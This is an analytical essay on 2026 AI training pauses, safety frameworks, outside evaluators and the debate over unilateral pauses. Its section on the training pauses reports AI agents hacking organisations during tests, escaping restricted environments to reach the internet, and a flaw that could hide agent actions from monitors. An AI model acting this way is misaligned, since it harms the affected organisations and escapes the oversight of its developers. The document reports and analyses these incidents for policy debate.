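The declaration gives some support to the argument about perverse incentives, since Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold before any released model clearly had. But it was also under pressure to make the announcement. Five days earlier METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with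 a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that she thought the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company that leaves an important fact out of a prospectus may be sued.

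### Who has to prove what

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers applied them. A year later, Anthropic similarly divided its policy into company plans and industry-wide recommendations.

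OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place unless it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic has a duty to delay only once it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards at full strength, while Anthropic may continue. DeepMind may wait for its rivals to act, but its wording doesn't specify how many must do so or what counts as similar action.

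OpenAI's version is better on this point, at least on paper. It also commits the company to telling the public when it lowers its requirements, whereas Anthropic's appendix doesn't require the company to announce that it no longer believes it is ahead. Anthropic's version is better in that it commits the company to raising its protections when competitors do well, while OpenAI's clause only allows for lowering them.

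### The least careful developer sets the standard

If every company's rule loosens when one rival cuts corners, that rival in effect sets the rules for all of them. For example, among the five invented developers from the discussion of the licence reply, the four more careful ones could each adopt a clause like OpenAI's and relax until they were one point safer than the worst.

| | Risks of the five systems | Overall risk if only the first system matters | Overall risk if each system adds its own |
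| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% | 8% | 34% |
| After | 11%, 11%, 11%, 11%, 12% | 11.2% | 45% |

All four are still more protective than the worst developer, so they have met that condition. They may also believe they have met the condition on overall risk. If only the first system matters, the developer that moved from 10% to 11% added 0.2 points to the total, and even the one that moved from 4% added only 1.4. Either might decide that its own increase was not meaningful, but together the four have raised the risk by two-fifths. Glover's bandits reasoned the same way when each took one bean from every plate.

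The least careful developer may lower its rivals' safety standards without noticing, and it doesn't have to be a major company. The word "frontier" in OpenAI's clause rules out a small firm with a weak model, but not a well-funded, impatient new entrant. Governments could stop standards from falling by setting a legal minimum, and Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged every developer's safety case.

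### Is an unaffordable promise worth anything?

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a rule no company can realistically keep protects nobody. If Anthropic had kept its pledge until a rival was about to overtake it, the board would probably have changed the policy then, in a hurry and under pressure from investors. Until then, governments and the public might have relied on a safeguard that didn't work. On this view, it was more honest to withdraw the promise early, while there was time to explain why and to press for rules that bind everyone.

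This is a good argument against relying on company pledges, but a weaker one for withdrawing them, because a promise can be useful even if the company eventually breaks it. Breaking it is public, so journalists, employees and legislators can respond, as they did in February 2026. If the rule includes the exception, the company can carry on without breaking its promise, and outsiders may not learn that the exception applied.

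The defence also depends on how far a pause would set the company back. A company that stopped for two years would very likely lose its place, but one that stopped for six weeks might well keep it. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delayed training run. One day's price is weak evidence, particularly as he published proposals for legislation at the same time, but the rise does not suggest that investors were about to dismiss him.

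Anthropic could also have replaced its open-ended pledge with a *conditional pause*, which one party begins alone and ends if rivals do not follow within a stated time. A company can work out the most it could lose from such a pause before promising one. The appendix sets a similar limit, since a delay ends when Anthropic's lead does, but Anthropic delays only when it is already well ahead, and it makes no offer that rivals could respond to.

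### Promises to stop if the others do

A company that won't stop alone can still promise to join a *mutual pause*, in which each party stops only because the others do. The StopTheRace campaign demanded such promises in March 2026. Hassabis has reportedly agreed in principle, and Russell counts him and Amodei among the executives who have said they would stop if everyone did.

These promises fit the many-revolvers objection exactly, since an executive who builds AI only because his rivals do can stop when they stop. The promise requires nothing of him until everyone else agrees to stop, so it is easy to make and hard to learn much from.

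Whether such promises could produce a pause depends on their exact terms. If every company promises to stop once the others *have stopped*, they can all keep their word forever without anyone stopping. If each promises to stop once the others *have made the same promise*, the last one to sign triggers the pause for all of them. They would still need a common date and a way to check on one another.

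If each developer independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all of them agree is about 51% with three developers and 33% with five. A company that requires more rivals to join is better protected against being overtaken, but is less likely ever to have to stop.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as The Journal reported. It set demanding requirements for a pause, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions and each be able to verify that the others had stopped. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai took this to mean that both the United States and China would have to take part.

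According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation needed. The point about leadership repeats the careful-player argument, and the point about deliberation is doubtful, because a leading company that stopped and explained why would probably start a good deal of it. Anthropic also pointed out that earlier systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long". If that is true, waiting for verification may amount to not pausing at all.

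Slowing down has had more support than stopping. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow its pace, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. But companies can support a slower pace without agreeing on a speed, which isn't possible with a halt.

By November, Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. This differs from wanting the world to have the option of pausing, and it weakens any earlier suggestion that Anthropic would stop if others did.

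In the same essay, he promises that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, and he attaches no condition about rivals. This is consistent with the company's policy, which holds that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The careful-player argument depends on the careful developer's system being safer than the alternatives. If nobody can build AI safely, Anthropic's system would be about as dangerous as anyone else's, so the world would lose little without it.

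That leaves the case where Anthropic believes safe AI is possible but its own safeguards are not ready. Anthropic wrote its 2023 pledge for this case. A company with Amodei's view of the technology is much more likely to face this situation than to conclude that safety is impossible. What Anthropic has now promised to do in it depends on how far behind its rivals are.

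## The training pauses of 2026 and how rivals responded

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused or delayed training four times without waiting for rivals to agree, and OpenAI also shelved a model it had been about to release. Evidence about the many-revolvers objection is therefore no longer limited to promises and theoretical models. These decisions are the closest thing to a real test of unilateral restraint, but they are a poor test because most of the pauses were short, covered only part of the company's work, and followed the company's own accident.

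The pauses affected two stages of training. In *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns general abilities by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Stopping reinforcement learning mainly prevents accidents, since a model using tools can break into computer systems, while delaying pre-training mainly postpones a more capable model.

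| Company and dates | What stopped | Reason | What continued | What rivals did meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, several weeks in July and August | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier reinforcement learning | Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests | Releases, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
| OpenAI, two weeks in August, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The July attack on Hugging Face | Plans to release GPT-6 Astra, which began reaching customers on 3 September | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
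| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools | A research model reached the internet | Security tests in which agents tried to escape | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns | Frontier training, from 1 October | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
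| Anthropic, November to January at the earliest | Pre-training of its next frontier model | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it | Smaller-scale research | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence |

### Stopping after an accident

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Its September post *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted, and GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days after the restart.

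Anthropic's summer pause became public only at the end of August. The company had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found the three break-ins, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal that it had paused some advanced training. Rivals could hardly have responded during the pause, since Anthropic hadn't told them about it.

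OpenAI's second pause was broader and lasted 11 days. One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a compression tool used by a lot of web software, and Brotli's developers released new versions after OpenAI told them about it.

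So stopping alone did some good, even though rivals kept building. OpenAI's systems were presumably harder to escape from on 1 October than on 20 September, and people with no connection to the company got a security fix. That counts against the strong form of the objection, at least for accidents. But most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on an earlier review of its internal systems, which had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

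OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. If a competitor had paused in sympathy, it could have been the only company still paused for those three weeks without knowing it.

The pause did not stop OpenAI from publishing for long. On 6 October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). It later published data on how well its successive models predict text. thezvi called this an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

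### Whether rivals stopped too

There is no public evidence that any company stopped training because a rival had. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning in the summer, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own agents.

Other companies had similar accidents. In August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May. Neither is known to have paused training as a result. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns, but according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he mentioned the delay while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

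It is harder to tell whether rivals took advantage of the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Neither company could have built a model in that time, so both models were almost certainly in development before the pause. The releases show that rivals carried on as planned, which is the weak form of the objection, but not that anyone sped up to exploit the pause.

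The 2026 pauses do not show whether rivals would slow down if one laboratory nearly stopped its capability research, as Gan's model predicts. Laboratories plan large training runs months ahead, so an 11-day pause gives a competitor little reason to change its plans. A laboratory would have to halt for much longer to find out how rivals respond to a long halt.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned that week and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

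Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes two changes that Amodei thought had made safeguards more urgent. Models were increasingly able to help build their successors, and there had been a string of safety incidents. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company should permanently admit embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress.
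3. Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic took only the first step alone. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Amodei said he wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but was not asking anyone to halt training.

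Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing. He called the evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities.

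Musk's qualification removes most of what he had agreed to. Holding back a release protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but the summer's accidents happened during training and testing, before release. If research continues at full speed, companies can use their unreleased models to build the next ones, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down.

### The promise that OpenAI matched

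OpenAI made a specific promise to match only one of the three steps, the evaluators. What happened next is a useful test of the race to the top because outsiders can compare what each company promised with what it did.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the talks quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Anthropic said the two people's account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking for approval over the full text of reports. One of the two people said Anthropic's position seemed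 to have shifted by 8 October.

A week later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

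OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, a little over nine weeks after Altman's pledge:

- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training.
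- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training.

These are serious projects by credible organisations, and even thezvi, who thinks OpenAI has broken its pledge, thinks people should be pleased that they are happening. But if someone at OpenAI who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

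OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Altman therefore copied Anthropic's promise within a day, and OpenAI adopted a weaker version of its practice two months later. That is still some success for the race to the top, but it's hard to know how much of the credit belongs to Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. It cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies and President Trump had signed in late September. California also sued OpenAI that week over what its attorney general called a loss of control in some 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so OpenAI had its own reasons to invite inspectors in.

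METR now works inside both companies, so it could judge better than either of them which is more careful, if they let it publish the result. That may matter more than the wording of the access rules.

### A delay with no accident behind it

Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run is the year's only pause that wasn't a response to an incident. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Besides moving staff to safety and security work, the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

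OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. This would start with showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggested measuring progress through the levels by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

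Altman and Brockman responded to Amodei's argument but did not match his delay. They wanted the whole industry to agree on common rules, because they thought a more cautious company would otherwise lose out to competitors who ignored the risks. This was the many-revolvers objection, made just after their company's closest rival had announced that it was stopping some of its work.

The delay didn't depend on what OpenAI did, though, because Amodei tied its length to Anthropic's own progress on safety. He didn't offer a conditional pause, so OpenAI's failure to stop doesn't tell us much about whether it would accept one. It does suggest that setting an example isn't enough, although a few days is a short time for a company to rearrange its training.

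### What stopping cost

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leads in AI are so short. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half the lead. He puts the lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so the same delay would use up 12% to 23% of it. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, six weeks of work now is equal to about twelve at the old pace.

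These figures are probably too high, because Anthropic hasn't stopped everything. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some, though far from all, of the lost time. The engineers who have moved to safety work may be the larger loss if they stay there after January.

Investors didn't seem worried about the November delay, since Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day of the announcement. In September, however, Martin noted that AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown. Investors may fear a slower industry more than a six-week delay at one company. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having raised about $81 billion when it went public 11 days before the announcement.

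OpenAI's revenue shows no sign of damage either. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for that figure at the end of September, and a mid-August report had put it above $40 billion. Even if both numbers are roughly right, they are weak evidence that pausing did no harm, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pause.

Model rankings look worse for OpenAI. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with a score of 53 on a combined index of tests, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led the same index with 58. The second training pause can't have caused this, since Opus 5.5 came out two days after it started. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more, because it could have released that model in response. If so,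 the training pauses did OpenAI fairly little harm, though they got more attention.

So companies can pause for a few weeks without much harm to their competitive position, at least when their rivals are having their own troubles. We can't tell from the record how much harm a six-month pause would do.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think leading companies make these calls for restraint to protect themselves. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing *regulatory capture* by spreading fear. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors.

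The charge came up again in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics called the statement regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naive about China. They also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own.

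Anyone who accepts the many-revolvers objection can answer that last complaint by saying that no single company can stop the industry. But the signatories came from several laboratories, which weakens this reply. The pauses that followed are a partial answer, since they show companies voluntarily stopping some of their own work.

Critics got better evidence in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's main lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Suspicion on that point was reasonable, because a company that wanted weak national rules would want them to override stricter state ones.

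Amodei took the opposite view in his November essay. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued for harm. He added that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The economist Alex Tabarrok has defended the industry on different grounds, arguing that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and people are wary of the companies.

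Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on how the rule works. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and a law halves everybody's speed. The second company now needs twelve months to reach the first one's current position, so the law has doubled the lead. If the law instead blocks any model above a certain capability until its safeguards are good enough, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up.

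Amodei considered both kinds of rule and prefers the second, which a leader trying to protect its position should like less. It would still favour whichever company meets the safety requirements first, and Anthropic no doubt expects to be that company. Mandatory testing would also burden a small developer more than a company with $81 billion in new money. The suspicion of self-interest is fair enough to justify keeping the companies from writing the thresholds themselves, and Amodei says a government agency should set them.

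## The dispute of late 2026 over stopping alone

The companies that paused in 2026 decided for themselves how much to stop and when to restart. By that autumn, some people worried about AI were calling for much more, urging safety-minded companies to stop even if no rival followed and urging employees to resign. In late October the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA", an essay attacking this strategy, and the argument it started continued into December.

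Alexander doesn't oppose pausing. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier piece on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is a dialogue in which a supporter proposes that America and China stop training new models together. The opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused, which exasperates the supporter, because neither country would race in a mutual pause. "Against SURA" is about a pause by one side, the proposal the opponent had in mind.

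### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander coined the name for the view that this is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the definition in his reply. It concerns anyone who is "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious and urgent problem:

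- Companies must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Alexander sorts the alternatives into two groups. *Plan A* is any plan that works towards a global pause, and *Plan C* is everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, breaks Plan C into four steps. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes the plan but grants that it makes perfect sense from the inside:

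1. The alignment-pilled companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. There may be only one such company by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

This adds a timetable to the careful-player argument, with the careful companies building up a lead to use for alignment research at the end.

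As thezvi reconstructs the essay, Alexander thinks that Plan A is the better plan and that people should try for it, but that it probably won't happen, in which case humanity's survival depends on Plan C. Plan A requires public awareness, well-informed politicians and technology for verifying that everyone has stopped. Plan C requires companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously. If those companies close and those employees leave, the people left to carry out Plan C will be the ones who cared least about alignment. So Alexander wants people to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C. He thinks SURA gives up preparing for Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A, and he doubts that it improves them.

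Alexander's worry makes most sense if only careful people will listen to the call to stop. The five invented developers in the discussion of the licence reply had risks of 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%. If the two most careful ones stop, and only the first system matters, the overall risk rises from 8% to 10%. But if each system adds its own risk, the overall risk falls from 34% to 27%, so even in this case his worry holds only if the first system is the only one that matters.

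### "Someone else will"

thezvi starts from a presumption against building. "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that," he writes, and he thinks anyone who carries on needs a very good reason. He agrees with Alexander about more than this suggests. He grants that Plan A probably won't happen, that Plan C accounts for many of the futures in which humanity survives, and that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it fully. He calls the point about Plan C's importance Alexander's strongest.

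Alexander compared working for an AI company to using its products, since customers help pay for the race. The comparison appalled thezvi, who sees it as the excuse that an evil act is fine if someone else would otherwise do it, and rejects that excuse completely.

The parallel between the customer and the researcher isn't absurd, but it breaks down because their contributions differ so much in size. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each is responsible for a share of the harm. If a company's revenue is $70 billion a year, a customer who pays $20 a month provides about one part in 290 million of it. One researcher on a staff of 2,000 provides one part in 2,000 of the research, a share almost 150,000 times as large.

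Although thezvi rejects the excuse, he doesn't claim that nobody may ever race. He says he isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), and he accepts that the benefits could at some point outweigh the wrong. He wants people who race for that reason to admit that they are doing something evil. Williams would probably find this too lenient, and Glover might ask what the admission adds.

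He also disputes how partial restraint would affect Plan C, the fallback. If every careful company shut down, nobody would be left to carry it out, but a few resignations or one company's pause of a few weeks would leave those companies in place. thezvi thinks it isn't obvious whether restraint on that scale helps or hurts Plan C, though he expects reasonable versions to help. For instance, a company that fears losing researchers over safety may be slower to cut corners.

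He thinks resignations obviously raise awareness. The best recent example is Jacob Coxon's, in the week of Amodei's September essay. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei gave other reasons, so nobody can say how much Coxon's departure contributed.

Alexander also described a consensus in favour of SURA among people in his circles. thezvi denies this, saying that even a weak version with some fallback is a minority position and that few people hold the full one. If he's right, Alexander's definition describes an extreme that most advocates of stopping don't defend. It could still describe how an employee understands a slogan telling them to quit.

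### A 90% chance of success

How much SURA would give up depends on how well Plan C would work. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Alexander said that a really good version, which he called Plan C+, had a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to think that one side could solve alignment alone with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months.

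Alexander explained that he derived the number from his estimate of the overall risk of doom, which is 25%. A really good Plan C+ would be much better than the situation he expects, so he took a little less than half of that, or something like 10%.

Alexander's estimate is weak evidence about whether nine months is enough time, because he started from his general level of worry and adjusted it without estimating how long the alignment work would take. Someone who started at 80% and made the same adjustment would get a risk of nearly 40% for the same plan and lead.

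thezvi shares some of Alexander's picture of how Plan C could succeed. Developers would string together ordinary safety methods until AI systems were good enough to take over the alignment research. But he sees several places where it could fail:

- The ordinary methods may not work even if developers apply them well.
- The laboratories may apply them badly, and their present standard of work makes him think this very likely.
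- People may ruin things with a well-aligned AI, because nobody has a good plan for what to do afterwards.

Suppose the plan has the same chance of getting past each of these three, given success at the others. For the plan to succeed 90% of the time, each chance would have to be about 97%. At 80% each, the plan succeeds about half the time, and at 50%, one time in eight. Alexander can reply that his 90% is for a *really good* version of the plan, which assumes that the laboratories do their part well. The other two chances would then each have to be about 95%, which is still very high for research that nobody has done.

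thezvi mentions the gloomier view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who holds that alignment requires hitting a very precise target on the first attempt and that AIs asked to do the research would miss something essential. thezvi finds this reasonable but isn't fully convinced. He strongly disagrees with Alexander's suggestion that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate humans. He says this would mean a model fresh from pre-training was virtuous until later training corrupted it.

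Habryka said a country should obviously be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory was working towards superintelligence. Alexander answered that this applies only in the small fraction of cases where the American government is convinced that alignment is a serious problem and China's is not. Habryka's fallback depends on governments being willing to use force, and Alexander's depends on a few companies being willing to stop at the right moment.

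### Irving's conditional pause

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied on 3 November. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he argues that Alexander had attacked a weak version of stopping alone, and had admitted as much deep into his essay. A better version would go roughly like this:

- A frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or also small-scale research aimed at improving capabilities.
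- The company decides for itself what counts as stopping, and can fit the definition to its existing teams and projects. This is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and disrupts less of its other work.
- It says that it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it fit better with what they do.
- Staff move to alignment and to products instead of losing their jobs.
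- If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

This conditional pause avoids much of the damage that Alexander fears. The careful company keeps its staff and income, and can return to Plan C afterwards with a smaller lead. Its work on products also weakens the claim that a company that stops must go out of business, although that work makes the pause less of a sacrifice and could pay for more computing power later.

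A company that stops alone may lose time to its rivals, and it can estimate how much in advance. If it pauses for two months and nobody follows, it loses two months of its lead. If the pause succeeds, every company stops for a year and the lead is unchanged. If a month of shared pause is worth as much as a month of lead, the attempt is worth making when the chance of success is above one in seven. The company also recovers some of the lost time, because its staff spend the two months on alignment. If that work is half as useful as it would be later, when models are close to the dangerous level, the threshold falls to one in 13.

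The pauses of 2026 don't show whether the chance would be even that high, because none of them came with an offer to keep pausing if others joined.

Irving also disagrees with Alexander about which kind of pause companies would accept. The promise "we will stop if you stop" seems obviously easier to get than "we will stop". A company willing to stop whatever its rivals do should also be willing to stop if they do, and some other companies would accept only the conditional promise.

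Irving thinks this is too simple. A company that promises to stop if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. A company that stops alone only has to know what it is doing itself. Rivals did not learn that OpenAI's autumn pause had ended until three weeks later, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed its run. It is debatable whether either counted as stopping.

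His own plan doesn't completely avoid the problem, because someone still has to judge at the end whether the others have followed. But by then one company has already paused, so if the evidence is unclear, that company has lost some time. If every company instead waits for clear proof that the others have stopped, unclear evidence means that nobody stops.

### What if everyone followed Plan C?

Buterin replied on 28 November with a mainly moral objection. He judges Plan C by a principle he learned partly from Alexander's essays of the 2010s. The principle is to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

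In one of those essays, Alexander called logical debate an *asymmetric weapon* because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since a bad person's punches hurt as much as a good person's, and someone who wins with symmetric weapons has won by luck.

Buterin thinks Plan C is the exact opposite of these ideals. He compares it with a brash post by an American technology entrepreneur and concludes that, despite the difference in tone, both amount to the same plan: AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it faster than the bad guys. The licence reply makes a similar complaint about companies that rank their own safety. Buterin goes further and asks whether the people on the other side might be right too. He suggests that in the average conflict, someone who feels sure they must win is attacking something with an equally valid claim. He has some sympathy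 for Chinese laboratories that publish their models, which would presumably be among the rivals to beat under Plan C.

Plan C also has a practical difficulty if several groups follow it at once. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a rival. If only the careful company doubles its speed, its lead grows, but if both do, the rival covers the same distance in half the time and the lead shrinks to three months. Plan C requires a lead at the end. Faster AI might also speed up the alignment work, but there would be half as much time for any part that depends on people, such as checking results or agreeing on what to do.

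SURA does very well on Buterin's test, because if everyone followed it, nobody would be building dangerous AI. The test's weakness is that not everyone will act the same way, which was Glover's point about states that disarm alone. Alexander objects that only the conscientious would follow SURA, so a call to conscience is also a kind of asymmetric weapon that disarms the careful side first.

He told Buterin that he did favour asymmetric weapons and bargains that benefit everyone. He said his first choice was a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second was a pause that the companies most concerned about alignment agree among themselves. He accepted Buterin's point that they might fail to agree, but said he had never claimed that people who tried hard for a bargain and failed should then press the better side to surrender.

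### Voting, Ukraine and a doomsday device

Alexander supported this reply with four analogies. He votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil, though he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender alone. He would like nobody to have nuclear weapons, but thinks no country should give up all its own while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it, because otherwise bad people would dominate the debate there.

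*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), published on 3 December, quoted these and offered four more. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, anyone who fires more than 100 nuclear weapons will cause human extinction. Badistan is building enough to threaten this, so Thirdistan races to make the threat first. In a third, opponents of a lethally addictive social network build an equally lethal competitor that they intend to fix later. In the last, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a rival's.

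| Analogy | Feature it shares with the AI race | Feature it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
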